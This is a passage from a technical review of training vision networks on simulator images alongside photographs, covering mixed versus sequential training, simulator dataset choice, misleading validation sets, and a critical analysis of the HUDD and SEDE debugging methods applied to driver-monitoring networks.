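These were single results without confidence intervals, so Burdorf and colleagues repeated the comparison with five training runs per method, using all their photographs and all their Synscapes images. They found no significant difference between sequential training (mAP 0.371) and mixed training (0.384). The two methods scored nearly the same on cars (0.636 and 0.635).

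For people, though, mixed training scored higher than sequential training, at 0.378 compared with 0.352, with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.013 over the five runs. A standard t-test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.01, meaning that so large a difference would be rare if the two methods were equally good. So this study is, if anything, evidence for mixed training, in the class where the simulator could help most.

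The choice of measure could explain some of the disagreement. A detector gives each box it draws a confidence score, and engineers discard the boxes below some threshold. Nowruzi and colleagues averaged precision and recall over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. A network that finds the same people with lower confidence loses more boxes at the high thresholds, so its recall falls and its precision tends to rise. Mixed training could plausibly lower confidence on photographs, because at least nine in ten of the training images were still coming from a simulator when training ended. Average precision depends only on how the confidence scores rank the boxes, so a uniform drop in confidence leaves it unchanged. If this explanation is right, lowering the threshold could undo much of the harm from mixing. The precision figures fit this explanation for people but not for cars, where sequential training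 had the higher precision in 18 of the 27 combinations.

The two experiments also differed in ways that would make the training order matter less in the later one. YOLOv3 had trained on COCO before it was trained on simulator images, so it had already learned to recognize cars and people in photographs. The 2019 detector had to learn this from a few hundred photographs. Nowruzi and colleagues also changed the learning-rate schedule for fine-tuning, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the order from that of the schedule. The two studies overlap most in their tests with Synscapes and the KITTI and Cityscapes photographs, and there their results for people nearly agree. In the 2019 study, recall for people at a 10% real share was 0.179 with sequential training and 0.166 with mixed training. The corresponding figures were 0.161 and 0.162 at 5%, and 0.154 and 0.158 at 2.5%.

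Jadon, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RealDriveSim*, made another comparison using laser scans of streets instead of camera images. They trained a network to label every point in a scan, using all the real scans in a dataset together with simulated ones. On one dataset, the mean intersection over union was 63.1% for mixed training and 63.5% for sequential training, against 60.3% for real scans alone. On another, it was 58.3% and 59.0%, against 50.6%. Adding simulated scans raised the score much more than switching from mixed to sequential training did.

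Neither method is generally better for vision networks, although the robot experiments described earlier mostly favoured mixing. A developer can try both, running each several times and comparing them with a score that doesn't depend on the confidence threshold. Nowruzi and colleagues point out that sequential training lets a company do the long simulator training once, then quickly fine-tune the same network for each region where it sells cars.

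### Which simulator images are worth adding

RealDriveSim is a simulated road dataset of 133,780 frames. Jadon and colleagues compared it with three older simulated datasets by training the same type of detector on similar numbers of images from each. They tested the detectors on photographs, fine-tuned them on the training photographs of Cityscapes or BDD100k, and tested them again. The mAP scores, in per cent, were:

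| Simulated dataset | Cityscapes, before | Cityscapes, after | BDD100k, before | BDD100k, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 9.9 | 61.7 | 7.2 | 20.3 |
| SHIFT | 14.9 | 63.0 | 9.8 | 20.9 |
| Synscapes | 44.1 | 62.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| RealDriveSim | 48.6 | 64.8 | 20.1 | 21.1 |

Before fine-tuning, detectors trained on the best and worst simulated datasets score 39 points apart on Cityscapes. After fine-tuning, the gap is three points on Cityscapes and less than one on BDD100k. A developer who can fine-tune on a full set of photographs therefore gains little from a better simulator. It is unclear from these results whether such a developer gains anything from using a simulator at all, because Jadon and colleagues report no detectors trained on photographs alone.

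A network's score on a single class before fine-tuning also poorly predicts its score on that class afterwards. The detector trained on SHIFT scored zero on riders in Cityscapes, but after fine-tuning it had the highest rider score of the four detectors. Training only on the CARLA images of Bavirisetti and colleagues gave a cyclist score of 0.005, but training on them before fine-tuning raised the final cyclist score from 0.537 to 0.591.

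The choice of simulator matters more when there are no photographs to train on, and resemblance to the target seems to matter more than realism. Jadon and colleagues trained networks to outline regions using only simulator images. Of the five datasets they tested, Synscapes gave the best result on Cityscapes, a mean intersection over union of 51.7%. On BDD100k it scored 35.4%, well behind the old Grand Theft Auto V images (43.7%), which show American-style streets.

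Developers can also let a network's failures decide which simulator images to add. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, did this for planners, networks that turn camera images into a driving path. They kept 85,000 real scenes fixed and chose from about 364,000 simulator scenes, which came from 3D reconstructions of recorded drives, rendered along new paths. Their method runs for five rounds:

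1. Train the planner and score its driving on 20,000 simulator scenes set aside for this purpose, sorted into 64 groups of similar scenes.
2. Estimate from earlier rounds which groups would gain most from more training scenes. (The first round skips this, since there is nothing to estimate from.)
3. Rank the candidate scenes by $(1+\alpha)(1-s)\,c$. Here $s$ is the planner's score on a set-aside scene, $\alpha$ is the estimated gain for that scene's group, and $c$ is the similarity between that scene and the candidate. Candidates that resemble the planner's failures come out on top.
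4. Add the top 50,000 or 100,000 to the real scenes and retrain.

The score has a maximum of 100 and combines avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and several other criteria. In tests on 12,146 real scenes, a planner called DiffusionDrive scored 84.2 after training on real scenes only. Adding 50,000 simulator scenes picked without guidance raised the score to 84.9, and adding 50,000 picked by this method raised it to 85.6. Selection therefore doubled the gain from 0.7 to 1.4 points. The planner scored 85.9 with either 100,000 selected scenes or 237,000 unselected ones, so selection can reduce the cost of training.

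### When the test set decides the answer

Ruan and colleagues report larger gains on a second benchmark, designed to be hard, which has 244 real scenes and 4,164 simulator scenes. Training on 100,000 selected scenes instead of 237,000 unselected ones raised the overall score by 0.9 points for DiffusionDrive and 3.1 points for a second planner, TransFuser. On the real scenes, the gains were 0.0 and 0.1 points. The benchmark's simulator scenes were rendered with the same technique as the training pool, and the selection method also gets its feedback from simulator scenes. Careful selection may well help more on hard scenes, but some of the larger gain could come from the planner getting better at simulator images, and the overall score doesn't distinguish between these effects.

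An experiment with event cameras shows how badly a partly simulated set can mislead. An event camera reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. Tan, B N and Chakravarthi (2025), in *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?*, trained a detector of vehicles and pedestrians at road junctions on seven sets of recordings, each about 2,300 seconds long. The first set came entirely from CARLA's simulated event camera, and each later one replaced another seventh with real recordings. The mAP scores, in per cent, were:

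| Real share of the training set | Validation set, about half simulated | Test set, day and night | Test set, night only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 1/7 | 19.0 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| 2/7 | 30.5 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| 3/7 | 31.7 | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| 4/7 | 31.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 5/7 | 33.2 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| 6/7 | 12.2 | 15.7 | 12.6 |

On the validation set, the balanced mixes do best and the mostly real mix does worst. On the test recordings, the network trained on the mostly real mix does best, and the day-and-night score rises by about 1.7 points for each additional seventh of real data. An engineer who used the validation set to choose a mix would have rejected the network that did best in testing.

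Simulated recordings carry about half the weight in that validation score, though a detector at a real junction won't encounter them. The collapse at six sevenths could also be one failed training run, since Tan and colleagues report only one per mix, but the steady rise on the test set doesn't depend on the collapse. They describe the test set as half simulated, like the validation set, in one passage and as entirely real in others. The scores fit the second description better, because the simulator-only network scored 18.3 on the half-simulated validation set and only 4.3 on the test set.

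The total length of the recordings stayed fixed, so the experiment shows that a second of real recording helps training more than a second from CARLA. No network trained on the real recordings alone, so the experiment does not show that the simulated ones were useless. The practical rule for choosing a mix is to use real images for validation as well as for the final test.

### What the averages leave out

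In these studies, even an average over a few classes can hide large changes. When Jadon and colleagues fine-tuned their RealDriveSim detector on BDD100k, its mAP rose from 20.1% to 21.1%. The score for people rose from 27.8% to 36.8%, but the score for buses fell from 24.8% to 16.5%. The score for trains was zero before and after fine-tuning, whichever simulated dataset the detector was first trained on, probably because BDD100k contains very few trains.

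A planner's combined driving score can rise while it gets worse at avoiding collisions. On the hard benchmark of Ruan and colleagues, increasing the number of selected training scenes from 50,000 to 100,000 raised DiffusionDrive's overall score from 32.4 to 33.5. On the benchmark's simulator scenes, however, its sub-score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 87.8 to 83.4. A developer choosing by overall score would have picked the planner that causes more collisions, at least in simulation.

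Adding real data can help much more in some conditions than in others. In the event-camera experiment, raising the share of real data from four sevenths to six sevenths improved the day-and-night score from 12.2% to 15.7%, but the night score only from 12.2% to 12.6%. Tan and colleagues suggest that the night score improved so little because the training recordings lacked variety at night.

Some teams remove difficult cases from their data before training. Nowruzi and colleagues kept only images taken in good weather and deleted every object shorter than 4% of the image height, about 15 pixels, partly because they considered distant objects less important for immediate decisions. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, but a distant pedestrian can matter a great deal on a fast road, and the measured reduction in real data doesn't account for detecting pedestrians that far away.

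Using fewer photographs also means training on fewer rare cases. Burdorf and colleagues drew their photographs at random, so a condition that appears in 20 of the 2,727 photographs would appear in about six of the 778 that were enough to match the average.

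## An industrial case: three driver-monitoring networks

Most of the experiments so far tested networks only on photographs. In their 2022 paper, Fahmy and colleagues tested three driver-monitoring networks on both simulator images and photographs, and found that the simulator scores were poor predictors of the real ones. Two of the networks did far worse on photographs than on simulator images, and the third did far better.

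### The networks and their data

One network locates 27 landmarks on the eyes, brows, nose and mouth. Its output for an image counts as correct if the landmarks are off by less than 4 pixels on average. The other two networks sort heads into the nine poses described earlier. Each was trained on images from a different IEE simulator.

IEE-Faces, the simpler simulator, has 13 parameters and seven preset faces (nine, according to a list of its parameters). It renders an image in 20 seconds. IEE-Humans has 23 parameters and takes 100 seconds per image. It also varies details such as age, freckles and skin shine. The landmark network had to learn from IEE-Faces, because IEE-Humans does not output landmark positions.

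The head-pose photographs came from BIWI, a public set of more than 15,000 pictures of 20 people. About 1,000 of the pictures show the two people who sat close enough to the camera. IEE supplied the landmark photographs from a private collection.

| | Landmarks (IEE-Faces) | Head pose (IEE-Faces) | Head pose (IEE-Humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulator training** | | | |
| Training images | 16,000 | 21,500 | 15,400 |
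| Accuracy on training images | 99.92% | 91.20% | 85.38% |
| Accuracy on simulator test images | 44.41% of 2,750 | 85.43% of 2,750 | 80.21% of 3,000 |
| **Fine-tuning** | | | |
| Simulator images | 3,000 | 21,500 | 18,000 |
| Photographs | 6,000 | 476 | 476 |
| Passes through the set | 50 | 9 | 28 |
| Accuracy on fine-tuning images | 95.44% | 95.35% | 90.23% |
| **After fine-tuning** | | | |
| Accuracy on simulator test images | 43.22% of 2,825 | 87.10% of 2,200 | 85.23% of 2,750 |
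| Accuracy on test photographs | 80.06% of 1,000 | 51.65% of 500 | 51.03% of 500 |

The last column gives two sizes for the same simulator's training set, 15,400 images in the first stage and 18,000 in the second. The team may have rendered 2,600 more in between, or one number may be a mistake. For a later experiment they kept 5% of the original simulator set, which came to 900 images and is consistent with a total of 18,000. Fahmy (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair*, repeats both figures without explaining the difference. Some of the other sizes are probably rounded, since no whole number of correct answers out of 500 gives 51.65%.

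### Wrong in both directions

If IEE required 75% accuracy, both head-pose networks would pass on simulator images and the landmark network would fail. On photographs, all three results would be reversed.

No single allowance for the sim-to-real gap would correct the simulator scores of all three networks. The head-pose networks would need about 35 points subtracted, while the landmark network would need 37 points added. The simulator scores also did not usefully rank the two head-pose networks, which were five points apart on simulator images before fine-tuning but differed by only about three photographs out of 500 after it.

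The landmark network's low simulator score comes from overfitting to its simulator training images, not from a gap between simulated and real images. Before it had processed any photographs, it got 99.92% of its simulator training images right but only 44.41% of the simulator test images. The likely cause is the small number of rendered faces. For their 2020 paper, Fahmy and colleagues trained a landmark network on six rendered faces and tested it on a seventh, and it scored 44.99%. That test set had 2,825 images, as did the one used for the 43.22% in the table, so they may be the same set. If so, the 43.22% measures the network's accuracy on a single rendered face.

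The simulator test may also have been harder than the photographs. In the 2020 data, heads turned as far as 88 degrees to one side, which hides half the face. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2020) generated tests for another IEE landmark network in *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search*, and kept all head angles within 30 degrees to match how drivers hold their heads. They also point out that a shadow can make a landmark impossible to find. The simulator still has an exact label for it, so the network's answer counts as an error.

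The 4-pixel limit could exaggerate any such difference. The network that Ul Haq and colleagues tested was trained on 18,120 simulator images, and its mean error on 2,738 others was 0.018 of the height or width of the face, whichever was larger. They considered this average accurate enough. On a face 220 pixels tall, an error of 0.018 is almost exactly 4 pixels. If Fahmy and colleagues' network had errors of that size, many of its answers would be close to the limit, and a small change in error could move a large share of images from wrong to right. A difference in face size between the simulator images and the photographs would have the same effect, because the limit doesn't scale with the face.

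### What the fine-tuning figures leave open

All three fine-tuning sets mixed photographs with simulator images. Photographs made up two thirds of the landmark set and between 2% and 3% of each head-pose set. Counting repeats, the landmark network processed 300,000 photographs, and the head-pose network trained on IEE-Faces processed about 4,300.

Fahmy and colleagues fine-tuned each network for enough passes to bring its accuracy on the mixed set above 90%. A head-pose network could get all 476 of its photographs wrong and still score over 97%, so its training accuracy doesn't show that it learned anything from them. The landmark network's training accuracy is more informative. It was 95.44% on 9,000 images, or about 8,590 right answers. Even if those included all 3,000 simulator images, the network got at least 93% of its 6,000 training photographs right. Its accuracy on test photographs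 was 80.06%, at least 13 points lower.

Fahmy and colleagues report no accuracy on photographs before fine-tuning, so the table can't show how much fine-tuning helped. Fine-tuning may have raised the head-pose networks' accuracy to 51% from near 11%, the rate expected from random guessing among nine classes, or their accuracy may have been 51% already. The team also didn't train a network on photographs alone, so the landmark network might have reached 80% without any simulator images.

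The table suggests that fine-tuning caused little forgetting. Accuracy on simulator images rose by two and five points for head pose and fell by one for landmarks. These differences are approximate because the test sets changed between the two stages, but none is close to the eightfold rise in error in the fluid-flow experiment. The networks probably forgot little because the fine-tuning set still included simulator images, as in replay.

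### Why the head-pose networks did badly on photographs

The small number of real images is the most obvious explanation, but comparison with the landmark network is weak evidence for it at best. That network had more than twelve times as many photographs and scored almost 30 points higher, but it also had a different task, a different design and photographs from a different source. Fahmy and colleagues also do not say whether the people in its test photographs were new to it.

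A low share of photographs could be a problem separately from a low number, and there is some evidence on this. As a baseline for their retraining method, Fahmy and colleagues trained the head-pose networks further on the same 476 photographs with only about 1,400 randomly chosen simulator images, which raised the share of photographs to a quarter. Accuracy on the test photographs rose from 51.03% to 55.57% for the network trained on IEE-Humans, but fell from 51.65% to 44.33% for the one trained on IEE-Faces. These are averages over ten repeats. In each, the team kept whichever of three networks did best on the test photographs, which inflates the averages. Accuracy fell for the IEE-Faces network despite this, so the fall is hard to dismiss, and raising the share of photographs was clearly not enough by itself.

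All 476 photographs show the same person, and the test photographs show another. Training on only one person makes it hard for a network to separate features that go with the pose from features that go with that person's face. Accuracy can fall sharply on a new face even without a change from simulator to camera. In the 2020 paper, a head-pose network of the same design, trained on six rendered faces, got 94.45% of its training images right but only 44.07% of the images of a seventh face.

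That result casts doubt on the 87.10% as well. The later network was trained on images from an IEE simulator with seven faces, and it scored about twice as high as the earlier one on simulator images. It had more training images and more passes through them, but the simplest explanation is that its test images showed faces from its training set. Fahmy and colleagues don't say whether they did. If this is right, much of the 35-point gap comes from the difference between familiar and unfamiliar faces, and a simulator score on unfamiliar faces would have been closer to the score on real images. The explanation works less well for IEE-Humans, because that simulator can vary a person's age and features instead of using a few preset faces, and its network still showed a gap of 34 points.

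Low simulator fidelity could also be a cause. Fahmy and colleagues warn that too many simulator images can teach a network false things about real people, such as that faces have regular shapes. The more detailed simulator gave no better result on photographs, but this is only weak evidence against low fidelity as the main cause, because the two networks differed in the number of training images and passes. Both simulators may also have lacked the fidelity the task needs, unlike the far more expensive face renderer of Wood and colleagues.

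The head-pose networks use AlexNet, a 2012 design that can learn from photographs when it has enough of them. In the 2020 paper, AlexNet networks trained on photographs alone reached 81.65% at recognising traffic signs, with 29,416 training images, and 84.11% at spotting eyeglasses, with 7,916. A newer network already trained on a large photograph collection would probably need fewer. The fruit detectors, for example, used only 50. AlexNet may therefore have worsened the effect of the photograph shortage without causing the gap.

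The labels are also worth checking, because the simulator's angles are exact while the BIWI angles are estimates. The 2020 paper set the border between "straight" and "turned" at 10 degrees from the centre. If the straight-ahead position differs by a few degrees between the two sources, some correct answers near the borders will count as errors. Wood and colleagues had to correct a similar mismatch in jaw landmarks.

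I suspect the biggest problem was having only one person in the training data, though I can't confirm this from these results. One network later reached nearly 70% after retraining on simulator images chosen to match the failures, without any new photographs, so a lack of real images cannot explain the whole gap.

### Runs that would separate the explanations

A few more training and test runs would tell these explanations apart:

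| Run | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Test the networks from before fine-tuning on the same photographs | How much fine-tuning helped or harmed |
| Train on the photographs alone | Whether simulator training contributed anything |
| Test on unused photographs of the training person | Whether the network fails on photographs in general or only on a new person |
| Swap the training person and the test person | How far the 51% depends on who is in the test |
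| Fine-tune on 119, 238 and 476 photographs of one person | Whether more pictures of the same person would help |
| Fine-tune on 476 photographs of one person, then on 476 spread over 20 people | Whether variety of people matters more than number of pictures |
| Test on rendered faces absent from training | How much of the gap exists inside the simulator |
| Train on equal numbers of images from both simulators, with equal passes | Whether the more detailed simulator is better |
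| Train a newer network on the same images | How much AlexNet limits the result |
| Count errors by distance from the class borders | Whether mismatched labels explain many of them |

Each training run needs several repeats, and the run with 20 people also needs new photographs. BIWI has enough people, but 18 of them sat too far from the camera, and enlarging their faces would blur the images, which could affect the comparison.

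The third run is the most useful for deciding what to do next. If the network does well on new photographs of the person it was trained on but badly on photographs of the other person, IEE should photograph more people, even if that means fewer pictures of each. If it does badly on both, more people may not be enough, and IEE should first look at the simulator, the labels and the training mix. The first run takes the least work because it needs no training, only the saved weights and the photographs the team had already used.

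## Using the simulator to explain and correct failures on real images

The three driver-monitoring networks gave about 690 wrong answers in total on their test photographs. To judge the risk, engineers need to know which conditions led to those errors. Photographs don't come with a list of these conditions, but they are known for a simulator image because someone had to set the head angles and the lamp position to render it. Fahmy and colleagues therefore looked for simulator images that made a network fail in the same way as the photographs had, and read the conditions off the simulator's settings. They then trained the networks further on more images of that kind.

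### Grouping the failed photographs

Before looking for causes, engineers have to separate failures that have different ones. They usually do this by eye, and may miss a cause that appears in only a few pictures. In their 2020 paper, Fahmy and colleagues proposed HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs), a method that groups failed images by what happened inside the network instead of by how they look:

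1. For each failed image, compute how much every neuron contributed to the network's answer. (A neuron is a single unit in a layer.) The scores for one layer make up a heatmap.
2. Rescale each layer's heatmaps to values between 0 and 1. The distance between two images is then the square root of the summed squared differences between their heatmaps.
3. Start with every image as its own group, and keep merging the two groups whose union adds least to the variation within groups.
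4. Choose the number of groups beyond which further splitting hardly makes them tighter.
5. Repeat this for every layer, and keep the layer with the tightest groups.

The contributions in step 1 come from a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the network's answer and works backwards, dividing the relevance $R_k$ of each neuron $k$ among the neurons that fed it:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}^{+}}{\sum_j a_j w_{jk}^{+}}\,R_k$$

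Here $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, and $w_{ik}^{+}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$, with negative weights counted as zero. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 0.4 and 0.2. The head-pose networks use the AlexNet design, in which a single layer can have 43,264 relevance scores.

HUDD groups failed images with similar heatmaps and assumes that the images in each group failed for the same reason. Fahmy and colleagues checked this on simulator images, where they knew every setting. For networks that classify gaze direction, closed eyes and head pose, they listed in advance the values likely to cause errors, such as a head turned as far as it goes. In 36 of 46 groups, at least one of the listed settings varied at most half as much as it did across all failed images, and its average was close to one of the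 listed values. One gaze group contained eyes with the pupil almost hidden, and another contained eyes looking straight ahead, for which the network had no class. Two head-pose groups had visible white teeth in common. Teeth were not on the list, so the team found this pattern only by looking at the images.

There was no such check on photographs. In their 2022 paper, Fahmy and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the groups is a possible weakness and cite the 2020 simulator results in response. Those results make the grouping plausible, but a network can fail on a photograph for reasons that never arise in a simulator, and nobody had listed those reasons in advance.

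HUDD divided the 690 failed photographs into 31 groups: 10 for the landmark network, 10 for the head-pose network trained on IEE-Faces and 11 for the one trained on IEE-Humans. The groups average about 22 photographs each. An engineer who looked at five from each group would inspect 155 photographs instead of all 690. All the head-pose test photographs show the same person, so 21 of the groups contain only failures on that person's face.

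### Searching for simulator images that fail the same way

The method for finding matching simulator images is called SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs). For each group of photographs, it runs three genetic searches. A genetic search starts with a set of candidates, here 25 lists of simulator settings. It repeatedly creates new candidates by combining and randomly changing the old ones, and keeps those with the best scores. To score a candidate, SEDE renders the image, runs the network on it and computes the heatmap.

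The purpose of the initial search is to find varied images that belong to the group. Let $d$ be the distance from an image's heatmap to that of the group's most central photograph, divided by the distance from there to the group's farthest photograph. An image with $d\le 1$ counts as a member. The search minimises

$$F = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } d \le 1\\ d & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s$, which is at most 1, measures how similar the image's settings are to those of its nearest neighbour among the candidates. Every member therefore scores better than every non-member, and members improve their scores by becoming less alike. Without this pressure towards variety, all 25 images might happen to have the same eye colour, and a rule learned from them could blame the eye colour.

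When one of these images does not make the network fail, SEDE searches for a nearby member of the group that does. While the network still answers correctly, images on which it is uncertain score higher, because they are likely to be close to a failure. Finally, for each failing image, SEDE looks for the most similar image that the network gets right, inside or outside the group. The resulting pairs show roughly where correct answers turn into wrong ones.

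Fahmy and colleagues report that the searches took an average total of 80 hours with IEE-Faces and 400 with IEE-Humans. These times are probably per group, judging by how long the simulators take to render an image. If so, one machine would need about six months for the 11 groups of the IEE-Humans network, although the searches for different groups can run in parallel.

SEDE's search found members for 27 of the 31 groups. In the same time, NSGA-II, a standard search algorithm, found them for 23, and a variant that archives varied results did so for 26. All four groups that SEDE missed came from networks trained on IEE-Faces, the simulator with fewer settings. For a fifth group, SEDE found members but none that made the network fail, which left 26 groups to analyse. Fahmy and colleagues suggest that jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw, possibly caused the failures in the fifth group's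 photographs. Engineers still have the photographs from the five excluded groups and would do well to start with those, since the simulator may be unable to produce what caused the failures.

Group membership indicates a closer match in some groups than in others. For the head-pose network trained on IEE-Faces, SEDE's images were on average 0.06 to 0.13 from the central photographs, compared with 0.44 to 0.48 for random simulator images that made the network fail. The landmark groups were much looser, with radii of 27 to 75. Random failing images lay 42 to 73 away on average, so in some groups almost any failing image may have qualified. Even a close match shows only that the heatmaps are similar, because the search minimised the distance between them. It does not establish that the simulator image and the photograph failed for the same reason.

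### How a rule comes out of the images

SEDE now has up to 25 failing images for a group and a similar number of passing ones, with all their settings. A rule-learning algorithm called PART looks for settings that separate the two kinds. It builds a partial decision tree, turns the branch that covers the most images into a rule, removes those images and starts again on the rest. The result is an ordered list in which the first line that applies decides. Fahmy and colleagues give this example for head pose:

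| Line | Condition | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head turned sideways by more than 50.34° | Wrong |
| 2 | Head turned sideways by less than 13.34° | Correct |
| 3 | Head tilted by more than 60° and turned by more than 30° | Wrong |
| 4 | Head tilted by 60° or less | Correct |
| 5 | Everything else | Wrong |

SEDE builds a single expression for failure by taking each line that ends in "wrong" and adding the condition that no earlier line applied. Line 1 stays the same. Line 3 covers heads tilted by more than 60° and turned by between 30° and 50.34°. Line 5 covers heads with the same tilt turned by between 13.34° and 30°. The ranges in lines 3 and 5 are adjacent, so under the combined expression the network fails if the head is turned by more than 50.34°, or if it is tilted by more than 60° and turned by at least 13.34°.

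This expression omits anything that the failing and passing images have in common. For example, if all the failed photographs show someone looking up, the simulator images of both kinds will too, and PART will leave out head angle because it does not separate failing images from passing ones. SEDE therefore adds the range that each omitted setting covers in the failing images. Here, it adds the condition that the head is raised by more than 10°.

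Adding ranges for every setting can make a rule too narrow. On average, 25 values drawn uniformly at random span about 92% of the possible range, so a setting that has no effect still loses about 8% of its range. With twenty such settings, which is possible in a simulator with 23, the rule would cover only about 20% of the images in which the real cause is present. Engineers who used the rule to estimate how often drivers encounter the hazard would get about a fifth of the true figure. They can avoid most of this error by dropping conditions that span nearly the whole range of a setting.

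### Testing the rules in the simulator

To test a rule, Fahmy and colleagues rendered 500 new images with random settings inside it and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on 500 random simulator images:

| | Landmarks (IEE-Faces) | Head pose (IEE-Faces) | Head pose (IEE-Humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of failed photographs | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Groups with a rule | 9 | 7 | 10 |
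| Accuracy on random simulator images | 43.2% | 87.0% | 85.2% |
| Accuracy inside the rules, lowest to highest | 2.0–39.2% | 6.2–79.8% | 34.0–66.6% |
| Accuracy inside the rules, average | 26.0% | 50.0% | 49.2% |

For 25 of the 26 rules, accuracy was significantly lower on images inside the rule than on images outside it. The published p-values are inconsistent with the reported accuracies, since two landmark rules have the same accuracy (32.8%) but different p-values. Recalculating the p-values with 500 images inside and 500 outside each rule still gives 25 significant results, so this part of the finding holds.

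Some rules are more useful to a safety engineer than others. Two of the rules for the IEE-Faces head-pose network describe conditions in which it is wrong at least 89% of the time, which can fairly be called hazard-triggering events. Another describes images that the same network gets right four times out of five. The network fails on these images more often than usual, but some other factor must determine which ones fail. The landmark network already fails on most random simulator images, so a rule with an accuracy of 39.2% gives engineers almost no information.

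All these tests used simulator images, although the rules are meant to explain failures on photographs. A rule could pass the test by describing a weakness that the network has in the simulator, even if that weakness had nothing to do with the photographs. This is a concern because the head-pose networks did far worse on photographs than on simulator images, so many of their errors on photographs probably come from something the simulator does not reproduce, perhaps an unfamiliar face. SEDE can describe a cause only in terms of simulator settings, so in such a case it would still return a rule about angles or lamps.

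The team could have partly checked the rules on photographs with little extra work, because the BIWI dataset gives three head angles for every photograph. For each rule, they could have compared the network's accuracy on photographs inside and outside its angle ranges. This would leave lighting and facial features untested, and it would need photographs that had not been used to create the rules. But if a network did no worse on real heads turned by more than 50° than on other real heads, engineers would know to discard that angle range as an explanation for its failures.

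### Retraining on the new failures

Even a doubtful explanation can lead to useful training images. Fahmy and colleagues rendered 50 images from each rule. They then trained the networks further on these images, all the photographs from the earlier fine-tuning, and a random 5% of the old simulator images. They kept the 5% because it included head positions missing from the photographs, and discarded the rest so that simulator images would not dominate the training.

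For comparison, they replaced the new images with equal numbers of random simulator images, or with random ones that HUDD had selected for their closeness to the groups of failures. These are the accuracies on photographs, averaged over ten repeats:

| | Landmarks (IEE-Faces) | Head pose (IEE-Faces) | Head pose (IEE-Humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training set** | | | |
| Photographs | 6,000 | 476 | 476 |
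| Old simulator images | 150 | 1,075 | 900 |
| New simulator images | 450 | 350 | 500 |
| **Accuracy on test photographs** | | | |
| Before retraining | 80.06% | 51.65% | 51.03% |
| With random new images | 77.41% | 44.33% | 55.57% |
| With new images selected by HUDD | 79.94% | 45.80% | 60.65% |
| With new images from SEDE's rules | 86.14% | 56.15% | 69.68% |

SEDE's images gave the best result for all three networks, beating random extra images by 8.7, 11.8 and 14.1 percentage points. The number of images and the photographs were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. Random extra images made two of the three networks worse, so rendering more images at random can do harm when there are few photographs.

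SEDE's lead could come from the link to the failed photographs or from training on harder images. Only about 13% to 15% of random images cause the head-pose networks to fail, compared with half of the images from SEDE's rules. Separating the two explanations would have required a comparison with random images that make the network fail, which the team did not run.

For the landmark network at least, resemblance to the failed photographs seems to matter as well as difficulty, though the evidence is indirect. The network fails on about 57% of random simulator images and 74% of images from the rules, a much smaller difference in difficulty, yet SEDE's images still led by 8.7 points.

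In the 2020 paper, choosing images based on the network's failures made much less difference. Fahmy and colleagues retrained a head-pose network with simulator images of two new faces and tested it on a third. Its accuracy rose from 44.07% to 68.13% when HUDD chose the images, and to 66.73% with the better of two methods that chose them at random. Almost all the improvement came from adding faces, which supports the suspicion that the main weakness of the later head-pose networks was also too few different people in their training images.

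Fahmy and colleagues do not report the retrained networks' accuracy within each rule, so a safety engineer cannot tell which hazards the retraining removed. They also do not report accuracy on ordinary simulator images after retraining. The new training set left out 95% of the old simulator images, so the networks could have forgotten situations that the photographs do not contain.

### Reuse of the test photographs

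The team measured the improvement on photographs that had already influenced the retraining, so these photographs were no longer a held-out real test set. SEDE had built its rules from failures on them, and in each repeat the team had kept whichever of three networks did best on them.

If the accuracies of the three networks vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best will be about 1.7 points above the average. The team selected networks the same way for the random and HUDD comparisons, so this bias should largely cancel between methods, but not in the comparison with the network before retraining. It matters most for the IEE-Faces head-pose network's gain of 4.5 points, which is only about 22 photographs out of 500.

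SEDE took its failures from the test set, which is harder to correct for. The networks did not train on any test photographs, so they could not memorise them. But the new simulator images concentrated on the conditions in which the networks had failed on this test set, and for head pose these were failures on one person. The network may fail in other conditions on a driver who moves or looks different, and the retraining could help less with that driver. HUDD also used the test-set failures, while the random images were chosen without them, so SEDE's lead over HUDD (6.2, 10.4 and 9.0 points) is a fairer comparison than its lead over random images.

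A better experiment would split the photographs by person into three groups, one to supply the failures, one to choose among the retrained networks and one to measure the result. BIWI had too few usable people for this. The team could have done it for landmarks if IEE's 7,000 photographs include enough different people.

Fahmy and colleagues do not list this reuse among the limits they discuss. Apart from the quality of the groups, their main concern is whether the results apply to other networks and simulators. They address this by saying that locating landmarks and classifying poses are common tasks in the car industry and that their two simulators differ in fidelity. They did not test road images because no industrial case was available. They defend using accuracy as a measure because safety standards suggest it.

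The results support using SEDE to choose training images, at least compared with random selection and with these simulators. The evidence that its rules correctly explain real failures is much weaker. An engineer can treat such a rule as a hypothesis and test it by photographing people in the conditions it describes.

### Starting from failures in simulation

SEDE can begin only after the network has failed on real photographs. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* presents MARTENS, a method that searches for failures in simulation instead. Its developers, a team from Polytechnique Montréal and the robotics company Sycodal, retrained the network on those failures before using real images.

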